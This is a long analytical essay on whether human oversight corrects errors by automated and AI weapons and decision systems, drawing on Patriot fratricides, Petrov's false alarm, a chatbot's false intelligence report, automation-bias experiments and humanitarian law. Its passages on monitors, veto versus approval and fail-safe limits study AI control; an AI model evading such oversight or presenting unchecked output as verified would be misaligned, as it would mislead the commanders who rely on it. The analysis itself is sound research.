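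The software's rule for recognising such missiles was very broad because its designers wrote it to cover the many types available worldwide. A narrower rule, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have excluded the Tornado. The designers relied on a second safeguard, an automatic radio exchange in which friendly aircraft identify themselves, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power fault. The battery's crew also had poor information about what else was in the air, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

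The crew therefore saw the jet labelled as a missile, received no reply identifying it as friendly and had very little time. According to the inquiry, the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the software. They followed the rules and fired. If they had waited a little longer, the jet's path would probably have stopped matching the software's rule for classifying missiles.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

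On 2 April, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The defence analyst Paul Scharre reconstructed the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because of interference between nearby Patriot radars. An officer told the crew to ready the launchers, intending to wait before deciding whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, the officer and crew here thought they were only preparing to fire.

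The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq was very different. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

This was a shift in proportions like the one with the school buses. Suppose that the software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In an attack with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, it would be expected to produce 0.05 false labels alongside 500 correct ones. With Iraq's numbers, the result is

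false labels: 41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1

share of "missile" labels that are false: 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31%

The one in 10,000 is a hypothetical figure, but the real outcome was of a similar order. The Patriots fired on nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of these eleven engagements were against their own side. A crew trained to trust the software in the first setting would have had much less reason to trust it in the second.

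### Five missiles that weren't there

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite alarm that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Four more alarms followed within minutes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarms were false.

No official report on the incident is public. The incident became widely known only in the 1990s, after one of Petrov's former commanders described it in his memoirs. Many of the details, including the reasons for the decision, come from interviews Petrov gave years later.

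The satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines. Their designers had chosen orbits that viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would appear against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night, the sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor. The designers had anticipated reflected light, but their solution failed in this alignment.

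Petrov knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars could have confirmed an attack, but missiles would have taken several minutes to come into range. He made his report before then, though by his own account he was far from certain, and the radars later showed nothing.

Five alarms might seem much stronger evidence than one. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of being false, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five were false would be

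0.001⁵ = 0.000000000000001

or one in a quadrillion. But the errors had the same cause. Once sunlight had fooled the sensor, more false alarms were likely, so the last four added little. A program that multiplied the probabilities would have become nearly certain of an attack that wasn't happening. Petrov's doubt about the small number of missiles came from knowledge about how states start wars, which the satellites couldn't supply.

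Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but his report was only one step in deciding whether to retaliate. Soviet commanders would also have looked for confirmation from the radars, and Russian officials have since said that no single person could have started or stopped a retaliatory strike. The case is good evidence that a person with relevant outside knowledge can reject a false alarm, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Petrov had accepted it.

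### A report in the right format

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the American armed forces. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The armed forces made plans to intercept the ship.

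Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up its answer in the standard format for intelligence reports. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

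CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. One of the four called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. The second claim is harder to support, because although boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, China might have responded only with diplomacy.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the error as a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. But CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts or misread a real entry for ordinary machinery. These errors would need different remedies. A rule that every claim must cite a document could expose an invention, but it wouldn't catch a misreading unless somebody opened the document.

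An officer who receives a report in the standard format can normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, because producing such a report used to require someone to go through them. That assumption failed here. AI can put any text into that format in seconds, so the format no longer shows whether anyone checked the sources, although readers may still rely on it.

The analyst knew that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion, but the commanders apparently did not. They might have checked earlier if the report had said so. It isn't clear what led officials to look again. A routine check before any boarding would count as a working safeguard, though a late one, but if somebody just happened to have doubts, it was luck. Schuler adds that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output.

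Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot failed because the war had changed since its training. Chatbots make such mistakes in peacetime too, but the war added time pressure and much higher stakes.

### Would more trust have helped?

A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have prevented some of these errors and made others more likely. The crew of the Vincennes would probably have held their fire if they had trusted their computer's altitude data. But trusting the satellites would have led Petrov to report an attack. The Tornado's crew died because soldiers accepted a false label, and the Chinese ship was nearly boarded for much the same reason.

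Neither instruction applies to the false missile that led to the F/A-18's destruction. People gave an order but misunderstood what it would cause, so they neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation to fire.

Independent information was a better protection in all of these cases. Petrov could compare the alarm with what he knew of nuclear strategy. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the intelligence behind the report. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had almost nothing to compare the label with, since the Tornado's identification signal and the battery's data link were both missing. The crew of the Sides, a few miles from the Vincennes, had a second opinion, but it didn't affect the decision.

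A person who sees only the machine's label can add very little. In the earlier example of a tractor disguised as a tank, a supervisor looking at the same heat picture as the software would often make the same mistake. Someone who had heard from a scout that the tanks left yesterday might not. (Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, test how people behave when they do have something to compare.)

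More time to decide also helps, but it isn't always available. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the Patriot crew while they waited.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

The people in these cases could stop after one mistake. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous weapon may do much more damage before anyone can correct it, even if it makes mistakes less often than a person.

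He compares four ways of attacking enemy radars, all with the same fault in the software that recognises targets. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. Israel's Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, but it destroys itself in its only attack. A reusable drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack could also search for hours, but the operator could refuse further attacks after the first error. Without that requirement, the same drone might keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

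A simplified version of Scharre's reasoning is

possible damage = harm per attack × attacks before correction × weapons with the same fault

If fifty drones are in the air with six missiles each, one fault shared by all of them could lead to 300 wrong attacks before the first drone lands. The fault may be very unlikely, but an army that looked only at the error rate would overlook how much harm it could do.

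The last factor is the least familiar, because human errors don't normally multiply this way. Scharre points out that people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, whereas identical weapons share the same software and its flaws. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail each day, and more than 25 will fail on fewer than one day in 10,000. If the failures all have the same cause, usually no drones will fail, but on one day in a hundred all 1,000 will. The average is ten a day in both cases. A commander could cover the independent failures with a few spare drones, but losing all 1,000 at once could lose a battle or kill a great many people.

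This is the danger raised earlier, that an enemy could defeat thousands of copies of one detector with a single disguise. Scharre adds that copies can also fail together without an enemy. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had missed how the software would react to it, and all the aircraft had the same software.

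Scharre's contrast is a little too generous to people, though. Several members of the Vincennes' crew reported that the airliner was descending, and each report made the next more believable. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the software, so many of them might have fired on the Tornado. Training exists partly to make soldiers behave alike. Still, the captain of the Sides saw the same airliner and reached the opposite conclusion, whereas identical computers with identical data would normally agree.

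### When working parts combine badly

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react to each other too quickly for people to step in. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident began with a leaking seal. Moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure, as intended, but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. In Scharre's view, they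 couldn't have known better with the information they had.

The Tornado was similarly lost to a combination of problems on one flight: an overly broad rule, a silent transponder, missing communications equipment and training to fire quickly. Removing any one of them might have saved the aircraft. The Vincennes accident also depended on a combination of factors, including a shared airfield, a gun battle and a misread number.

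Combinations like these are hard to test because there are so many. If engineers list 100 conditions that might affect a weapon, they can test each one in 100 trials, but there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Even an army that could run 300 trials for each condition could not run 300 for every group of three.

Calling such accidents "inevitable" can mislead, however, because any small risk adds up over many missions, as in the earlier survival calculations, whether it comes from lightning or complex software. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect surprises in complicated systems, but it doesn't predict how often they will happen. A fault that appears once in 20,000 flights could matter within weeks, while one that appears once in 20 billion might never matter.

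The accidents support a modest version of Reid's argument. Airliners, friendly jets and sunlight on clouds were all familiar, as was the apartment building that the Russian drone struck in Zaporizhzhia, but people had failed to list how such things would combine with a particular machine's rules. Reid's objection about incomplete lists therefore applies to combinations too, although testers who look for bad ones can find some of them. It is also easier to call an event foreseeable after an inquiry has spent months explaining it.

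### The accidents that leave no report

These cases can't show how often people correct machines, because inquiries usually follow accidents, and an operator who rejects a false alarm leaves no accident to investigate. Suppose machines make 100 serious errors, and people catch 90 and follow the other ten. If all ten lead to public inquiries, but only three of the 90 catches become known, the public record will contain 13 cases. People will have failed in ten of them, or 77 percent, although their true failure rate was 10 percent.

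The caught errors that become public are unusual too. The world learned about Petrov because the stakes were enormous and a retired general wrote his memoirs. The Chinese ship incident became news because aircraft had taken off and four people talked to reporters. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but there is no public account of those cases. An analyst who notices a chatbot's mistake and deletes the paragraph probably won't tell anybody.

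Unnoticed errors distort the record in the opposite direction. After the Vincennes fired, the missing airliner revealed the mistake within hours. A mistaken strike on an empty building, or on people the attackers still believe were soldiers, may never be counted as an error. Mistakes that lead to inaction are even harder to find. If the chatbot had described real nuclear parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off, and nobody would have had a reason to reread the report.

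## Whether human oversight makes up for the machine's limits

A person can sometimes recognise a situation that a system's designers didn't foresee, as Petrov did with the false missile alarms. Many writers therefore want people to keep the decision to attack. They argue that machine-learning models predict from past patterns, but an unforeseen situation needs a new interpretation of what is happening and what matters, which people can supply.

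The evidence so far largely supports the first two steps, at least for the detectors that current weapons carry. The third step is a claim about how people behave, often in a hurry and with poor information, and experiments can test it. Even if the third step is true, the conclusion follows only if the person can also reach the weapon in time.

### Prediction, judgment and explanation

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information from the available data, such as whether a warm shape is a tank. Judgment, in their sense, means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A drone needs both, because a sensible rule for attacking would be

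attack if p > harm / (gain + harm)

Here p is the probability that the object is a tank, "gain" is how good it is to destroy a tank, and "harm" is how bad it is to destroy something else. If a commander considers hitting a civilian vehicle nine times as bad as hitting a tank is good, the drone should attack when p is above 90 percent. If the commander considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. The software in the earlier tractor example gave a probability of about 97 percent, so the drone would attack under the first weighting but not under the second. The commander couldn't work out which weighting is right from more pictures of tanks.

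If people can settle such weightings in advance, they can hand the task to a machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and would leave strategy and command to people. They consider targeting risky to automate, because a weapon can have a precise goal and still act on a wrong prediction.

The tractor is an error of that kind. The commander's values were clear but the probability was wrong, and better judgment, in the sense used in Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), would help only by raising the threshold. The case for human control therefore depends on a second ability, noticing that the data no longer fit the situation. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this takes a person too, but they don't test how often people manage it. They also expect enemies to target human judgment directly,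 for instance with disinformation, and acknowledge that clear judgment may be as scarce as good data in war.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen focus on this second ability in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2024). They argue that command depends on abduction, which means reasoning from a puzzling observation to a possible explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, and they don't think more data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. For example, an officer who hears that a tank has sat in the same field for two days with its engine hot might guess that it is a decoy with a stove inside, even without having heard of such a trick.

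Hunter and Bowen's claim is too strong for AI in general, because a chatbot given a description of the field may also suggest a stove. The claim is more convincing for a drone's detector, which can only score an object against a few fixed labels, none of which is "stove".

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that good soldiers see what a situation calls for without following rules, and that nobody can write down how they do it. They reason that if people could, somebody would probably have programmed it already. But a machine may not need written rules to gain this ability. Nobody can write down complete rules for telling a tank from a bus in a photograph either, yet models learn to do it from examples.

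Their example of a bathing soldier is more persuasive. A targeting system may correctly label him as an enemy combatant, whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but fail to account for the reasons many soldiers would hold their fire.

### What only an outside source can settle

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal argument, about AI agents in general and not weapons. If two situations leave exactly the same record inside a system, but the system is doing its job in only one of them, a monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both. It will therefore be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. The paper gives the example of a made-up reference in a scientific article, which can look just like a real one. A reader can tell that it is made up only by searching for the cited work.

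The proof shows that the missing information has to come from outside, but not necessarily from a person. A scout who has walked past the field could supply what the heat picture of the disguised tractor lacks, but so could a radar that detects a thin metal shell, or a database of known decoys.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this and allow machines to do much of the checking, but they say only people and institutions should have the authority to set and revise a system's goals. This position supports having a commander who decides what a drone is for and answers for that decision. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

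### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own experience to argue for human control. In August 2009 his platoon of U.S. Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the platoon and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

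Ramos still thinks people should make such decisions in close ground combat. He describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and says soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors.

Ramos's own case supports a narrower conclusion. He had the context, experience and training, and still got it wrong. The three reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, since men who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to interpret movement as one. A machine that combined the same reports would probably have recommended firing too. Ramos lacked information that contradicted the reports, such as the exact position of every friendly soldier. He suggests that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions,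 which is a good use for it and doesn't require letting it make the decision.

He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Accepting responsibility matters for discipline, the law and the wounded men, and a machine can't do it. But an army could have this benefit without making fewer mistakes, or the reverse.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which part of the plane was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at it. In most rounds a team-mate then offered an opinion, and the participant could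 change their answer. The instructions described the team-mate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer about 20 percent of the time after getting its advice. The rate was 25 percent among people who knew a little and 16 percent among those who knew most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The differences are modest, and switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

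The participants also did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 out of five right even without time pressure. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may be reasonable doubt about their own judgment.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a printed guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a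 thoroughly tested team-mate as for one still in testing, while the other group switched at about the same rate for both.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that cadets caught 92 percent of the AI's errors, because some had made the same error before they saw the advice. It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the students. They had practised decision-making with AI, but they were also better at recognising the planes to begin with, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with the students' 52 percent. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but not for every other difference between the 2025 cadets and the 2022 students.

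Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of these rounds, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is doubtful. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it probably includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets who kept their correct answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice.

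People did much worse in an experiment that gave them nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol. They said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but didn't say that its opinions were random.

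When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and their decision about firing 61.9 percent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before they heard the robot to 53.8 percent in the trials where it disagreed.

They didn't follow it blindly, however. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been

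(0.417 × 72.1%) + (0.583 × 27.9%) = 46%

The actual figure was about eight points higher, so people were more willing to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to reverse a judgment that civilians were present. But the people who reversed had been less sure of their first answers, and an unforeseen situation is likely to make anyone unsure.

Holbrook and colleagues didn't try to imitate real military procedure, and a real supervisor could usually look at the video again. Still, the two experiments suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they can check it against evidence. This fits the accident cases, in which independent information was the best protection.

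None of these experiments tested whether people catch an unfamiliar kind of error. Every plane was friendly or hostile, every place held enemies or civilians, and wrong advice always gave the other of the two labels. A better test would let participants get used to an AI that is nearly always right, then show them something that fits neither category, such as a stove in a tractor. Until someone runs such a test, the third step of the argument rests on individual cases such as Petrov's, which come from a badly distorted record.

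Research on other tasks gives some reason for caution about human oversight. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. A reviewer can miss the machine's errors and also replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

Their own model shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose a system completes 100 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and a person checks the work after every 13. The risk that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is then at most

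1 − [p¹³ + (1 − p¹³) × q]⁸

where p is 0.95 and q is the share of faulty stretches that the person puts right. If q is 99 percent, the limit is 3.8 percent. If q is 80 percent, it rises to 56 percent. The model also assumes that the person never spoils correct work, which Holbrook's participants often did.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* blames the main risks of military AI on over-reliance and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology itself. This understates the technology's role, since a supervisor who relies on a detector can be misled only if the detector is wrong.

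### The case for letting the machine decide

An unforeseen situation is new to the human supervisor as well as the machine. People are also poor judges of their own uncertainty. A survey of about 2,000 national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Reid criticizes machines for treating the unknown as if it had been measured, and many officials make the same mistake. Combat makes human judgment worse by adding fear and exhaustion.

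*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, lists the usual advantages as speed, precision and fewer losses on one's own side. A machine also doesn't tire. If it makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, requiring the soldier's approval could kill more people than it saves.

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still help if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a detector mislabels 10 percent of unusual civilian vehicles as tanks, and a person mislabels 30 percent. If their errors are independent, a drone that attacks only when both classify a vehicle as a tank would attack 3 percent of these vehicles instead of 10 percent, but it would also miss every real tank that the person fails to recognise. The benefit may disappear if both rely on the same thermal image, since their errors are then more likely to coincide.

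Participants in the experiments gave their own answer first and then changed it after hearing the machine's. An army could prevent such changes by having the supervisor label the object without seeing the machine's label. The drone would attack only if the two labels matched. Trust in the machine could then not lead the supervisor to change "bus" to "tank", but this method takes more of the supervisor's time.

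Wood and Rebera offer a different solution to fatigue. They treat judgment as a supply that runs down during the day, and want a commander to use opaque AI systems only when it would otherwise run out. But a commander is most likely to run out when the enemy does several unexpected things at once, which is also when a trained model is least reliable. Wood and Rebera add that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgment left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. That would leave little for a surprise in the evening, so Reid's point about keeping a reserve seems to apply to a commander's attention too.

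Speed is the strongest reason to leave people out of the decision. If a ship's radar detects a missile 14 kilometres away flying at 700 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. A person may need most of that time to understand the warning, and several missiles may arrive together. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants people to verify lethal actions but also describes commanders who have to act faster than their experience allows. Commanders under that pressure won't always have time to verify.

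This argument doesn't cover every weapon. A missile over the open sea is fast and resembles few other things, so a commander can decide in advance to let the ship shoot down anything that behaves like one. But the operator of a drone that searches for tanks for twenty minutes may have several minutes to look at a vehicle, unless the enemy is about to escape.

Sometimes an army creates the time pressure itself by cutting staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, American units using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps find targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That reduction also removes many of the people who might have noticed something odd.

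*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Outdated data was the likely cause, and Maven's part in it remains unclear. Reviewing each of the 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, or about 21 people working an eight-hour shift. An army that can plan 1,000 strikes can find that many reviewers, but it has to decide to do so and to give them newer information than the machine had.

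Keating also cites *+972 Magazine*'s report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked suspected Hamas members as targets and erred in up to 10 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of reviewers having only seconds for each target were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the policy was more at fault than inattentive reviewers, and more attentive reviewers following it would have approved many of the same strikes.

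Jamming creates a harder problem, because an operator can't correct a drone that no longer receives commands. The drone could break off its attack whenever its link fails, but then the enemy could stop every one with a jammer. Terminal guidance avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't help if the army needs to search an area its radio signals can't reach.

Finally, when a drone costs only a few hundred dollars, a unit can accept that it will sometimes dive into a burnt-out wreck, especially if the alternative is to send soldiers. Low prices also let an army launch more drones than it has pilots. But they don't reduce the harm to civilians, which any version of Reid's hedging also has to account for, and an army with thousands of drones has more chances to cause that harm.

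### What each form of oversight needs

People can control a weapon in several ways, and an unforeseen situation affects each of them differently.

| Form of oversight | What it needs to work | Protection when nobody foresaw the situation |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | A radio link, time, and information the machine lacks | Strong with independent information, weak without it |
| A person watches and can veto | The same, plus attention at the right moment | Weaker, because the attack goes ahead by default |
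| Limits on area, duration and target type | A working clock and an accurate position | Area and duration limit the harm whatever its cause, but target type fails if the detector is wrong |
| The machine stops or hands back control | A trigger that works, and a safe way to stop or a person who is ready | Good for simple triggers such as a lost link, poor for recognising something new |

Approval and veto may look similar on a supervisor's screen, but they differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Suppose the radio link works in 50 percent of attacks, the supervisor has enough time in 80 percent of those, and recognises 60 percent of mistakes when there is time to look. With a veto, the share of wrong attacks that the supervisor stops is

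0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24%

If each attack needs approval, a wrong one goes ahead only when the link works, there is time and the supervisor misses the mistake:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16%

In this invented example, requiring approval prevents 84 percent of wrong attacks, but it also prevents 60 percent of right ones because there is no link to the supervisor or not enough time. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is general. Requiring approval protects people even when the supervisor doesn't understand the situation, as long as supervisors refuse when unsure. It therefore suits an attack in a town, where a wrong attack is worse than a missed one, but works poorly for a ship under missile attack.

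Wood and Rebera point out that even with a working link, a supervisor may be unable to intervene because they understand the system poorly, have too many processes to watch, or are subject to automation bias. A supervisor in that position adds little safety but may still be blamed for failures.

Limits set before launch don't depend on anyone's attention during the attack, and they work even if nobody knows the detector's error rate. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide covers 50 square kilometres in an hour, but only about 8 in ten minutes. If civilian vehicles are spread evenly, cutting the search from an hour to ten minutes reduces the expected number of mistaken detections to a sixth, whether the detector misidentifies 1 percent or 40 percent of them. During a ten-minute search, the commander's knowledge of the area also becomes at most ten minutes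 older than it was at launch, which leaves less time for refugees to arrive or for the tanks to leave.

Wood and Rebera object that setting limits requires some understanding of what mistakes the system might make. That is true of limits on target type, which depend on the detector's labels. It is less true of limits on area and duration, because a commander can find an empty stretch of ground without knowing anything about neural networks. Such limits don't prevent mistakes inside the boundary, and an enemy who works out where the boundary lies can keep its tanks outside it.

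Learning theory has shown that engineers can't build a detector that recognises every new situation, so a machine meant to hand control back to a person may fail to do so. Even when it does, the person may not be ready. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases while taking away their practice on the easy ones. An operator who has watched a drone work without trouble for weeks may get control five seconds before impact, in a situation new to both.

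Simple triggers avoid part of this problem. A drone can break off when its link has failed for a minute, when its estimate of its position becomes too uncertain, or when two sensors disagree, much as Ramos wanted software to flag contradictions. If the drone identifies the tractor as a tank from its heat camera but not from an ordinary camera, it stops even if nobody had imagined a stove. The trigger fails only when a disguise fools both cameras or when stopping is dangerous.

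An army can combine these forms of oversight so that if one fails, the others remain. While the link works, a person could label each target independently and approve the attack. If the link fails, the drone could continue only for a few minutes and only inside an area that a scout or another aircraft has recently found free of civilians. Outside that area it would break off the attack. The person would then contribute most before launch, when there is time to ask the scout what is in the field. Such a drone would fail to attack some real tanks, and a commander who is losing a battle would be tempted to enlarge the area.

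## What law and military policy require

Limits on where and how long a weapon may search protect people even from mistakes that nobody foresaw, but an army has to choose to impose them. The laws of war already require armies to set some of these limits, and diplomats have argued for more than ten years about whether to require more. The diplomats' texts are good evidence of what states will accept but no evidence of what machines can do, since a rule that weapons must be predictable doesn't make them more predictable.

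### The forecast behind each duty

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 lists what people must do to spare civilians when they plan or decide on an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but customary law still binds it to the rules on distinction and proportionality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, applies them to autonomous weapons in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

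Distinction means attacking only military targets. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A soldier who fires at a tank in plain view can judge those circumstances when firing. If a drone will pick its target during the next hour, the commander has to forecast what will trigger an attack and whether that object will still be a lawful target by then. A tank almost certainly will be, but a bus that took soldiers to the front in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

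Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so the commander has to forecast both. The Lieber Institute article imagines a drone that searches 100 square miles for tanks for 24 hours. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it finds a tank in open country with nobody nearby, and a 10 percent chance that it finds one in a town, where the explosion would kill ten civilians. The expected number of deaths is

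0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

A commander might accept one death to destroy a tank but consider ten excessive. The ICRC holds that a commander may not average the harm across possible strikes and must make sure every one would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. On that reading, the drone may not search the town.

The duty of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. To choose between two weapons, they must forecast what each would probably do. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This is the protocol's main protection against what people failed to foresee, but it works only if somebody notices the problem and can still reach the weapon. Without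 a radio link, nobody can call off the attack after launch, so protecting civilians depends on the forecast made at launch.

The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. This presumption won't protect the tractor disguised as a tank if the software classifies it as a tank with a probability of 97 percent and nobody doubts the result.

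### Two meanings of "predictable"

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguished two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission.

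A landmine has high technical predictability because it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But it has very little operational predictability, because the soldiers who bury it can't know whether a soldier or a farmer will step there. A drone with a mediocre detector has less technical predictability, but its behavior is fairly easy to anticipate if it spends five minutes over a stretch of sea that contains nothing but one enemy warship.

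Test results measure technical predictability, and only for conditions like those of the tests. Operational predictability matters more in law because Article 57 concerns the effects of an attack. A commander can improve operational predictability by shrinking the search area, without improving the detector. In a busy town, though, the two kinds of predictability are hard to separate, because nobody can anticipate the attack's effects without knowing how the detector responds to everything on the street.

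### What the ICRC would ban

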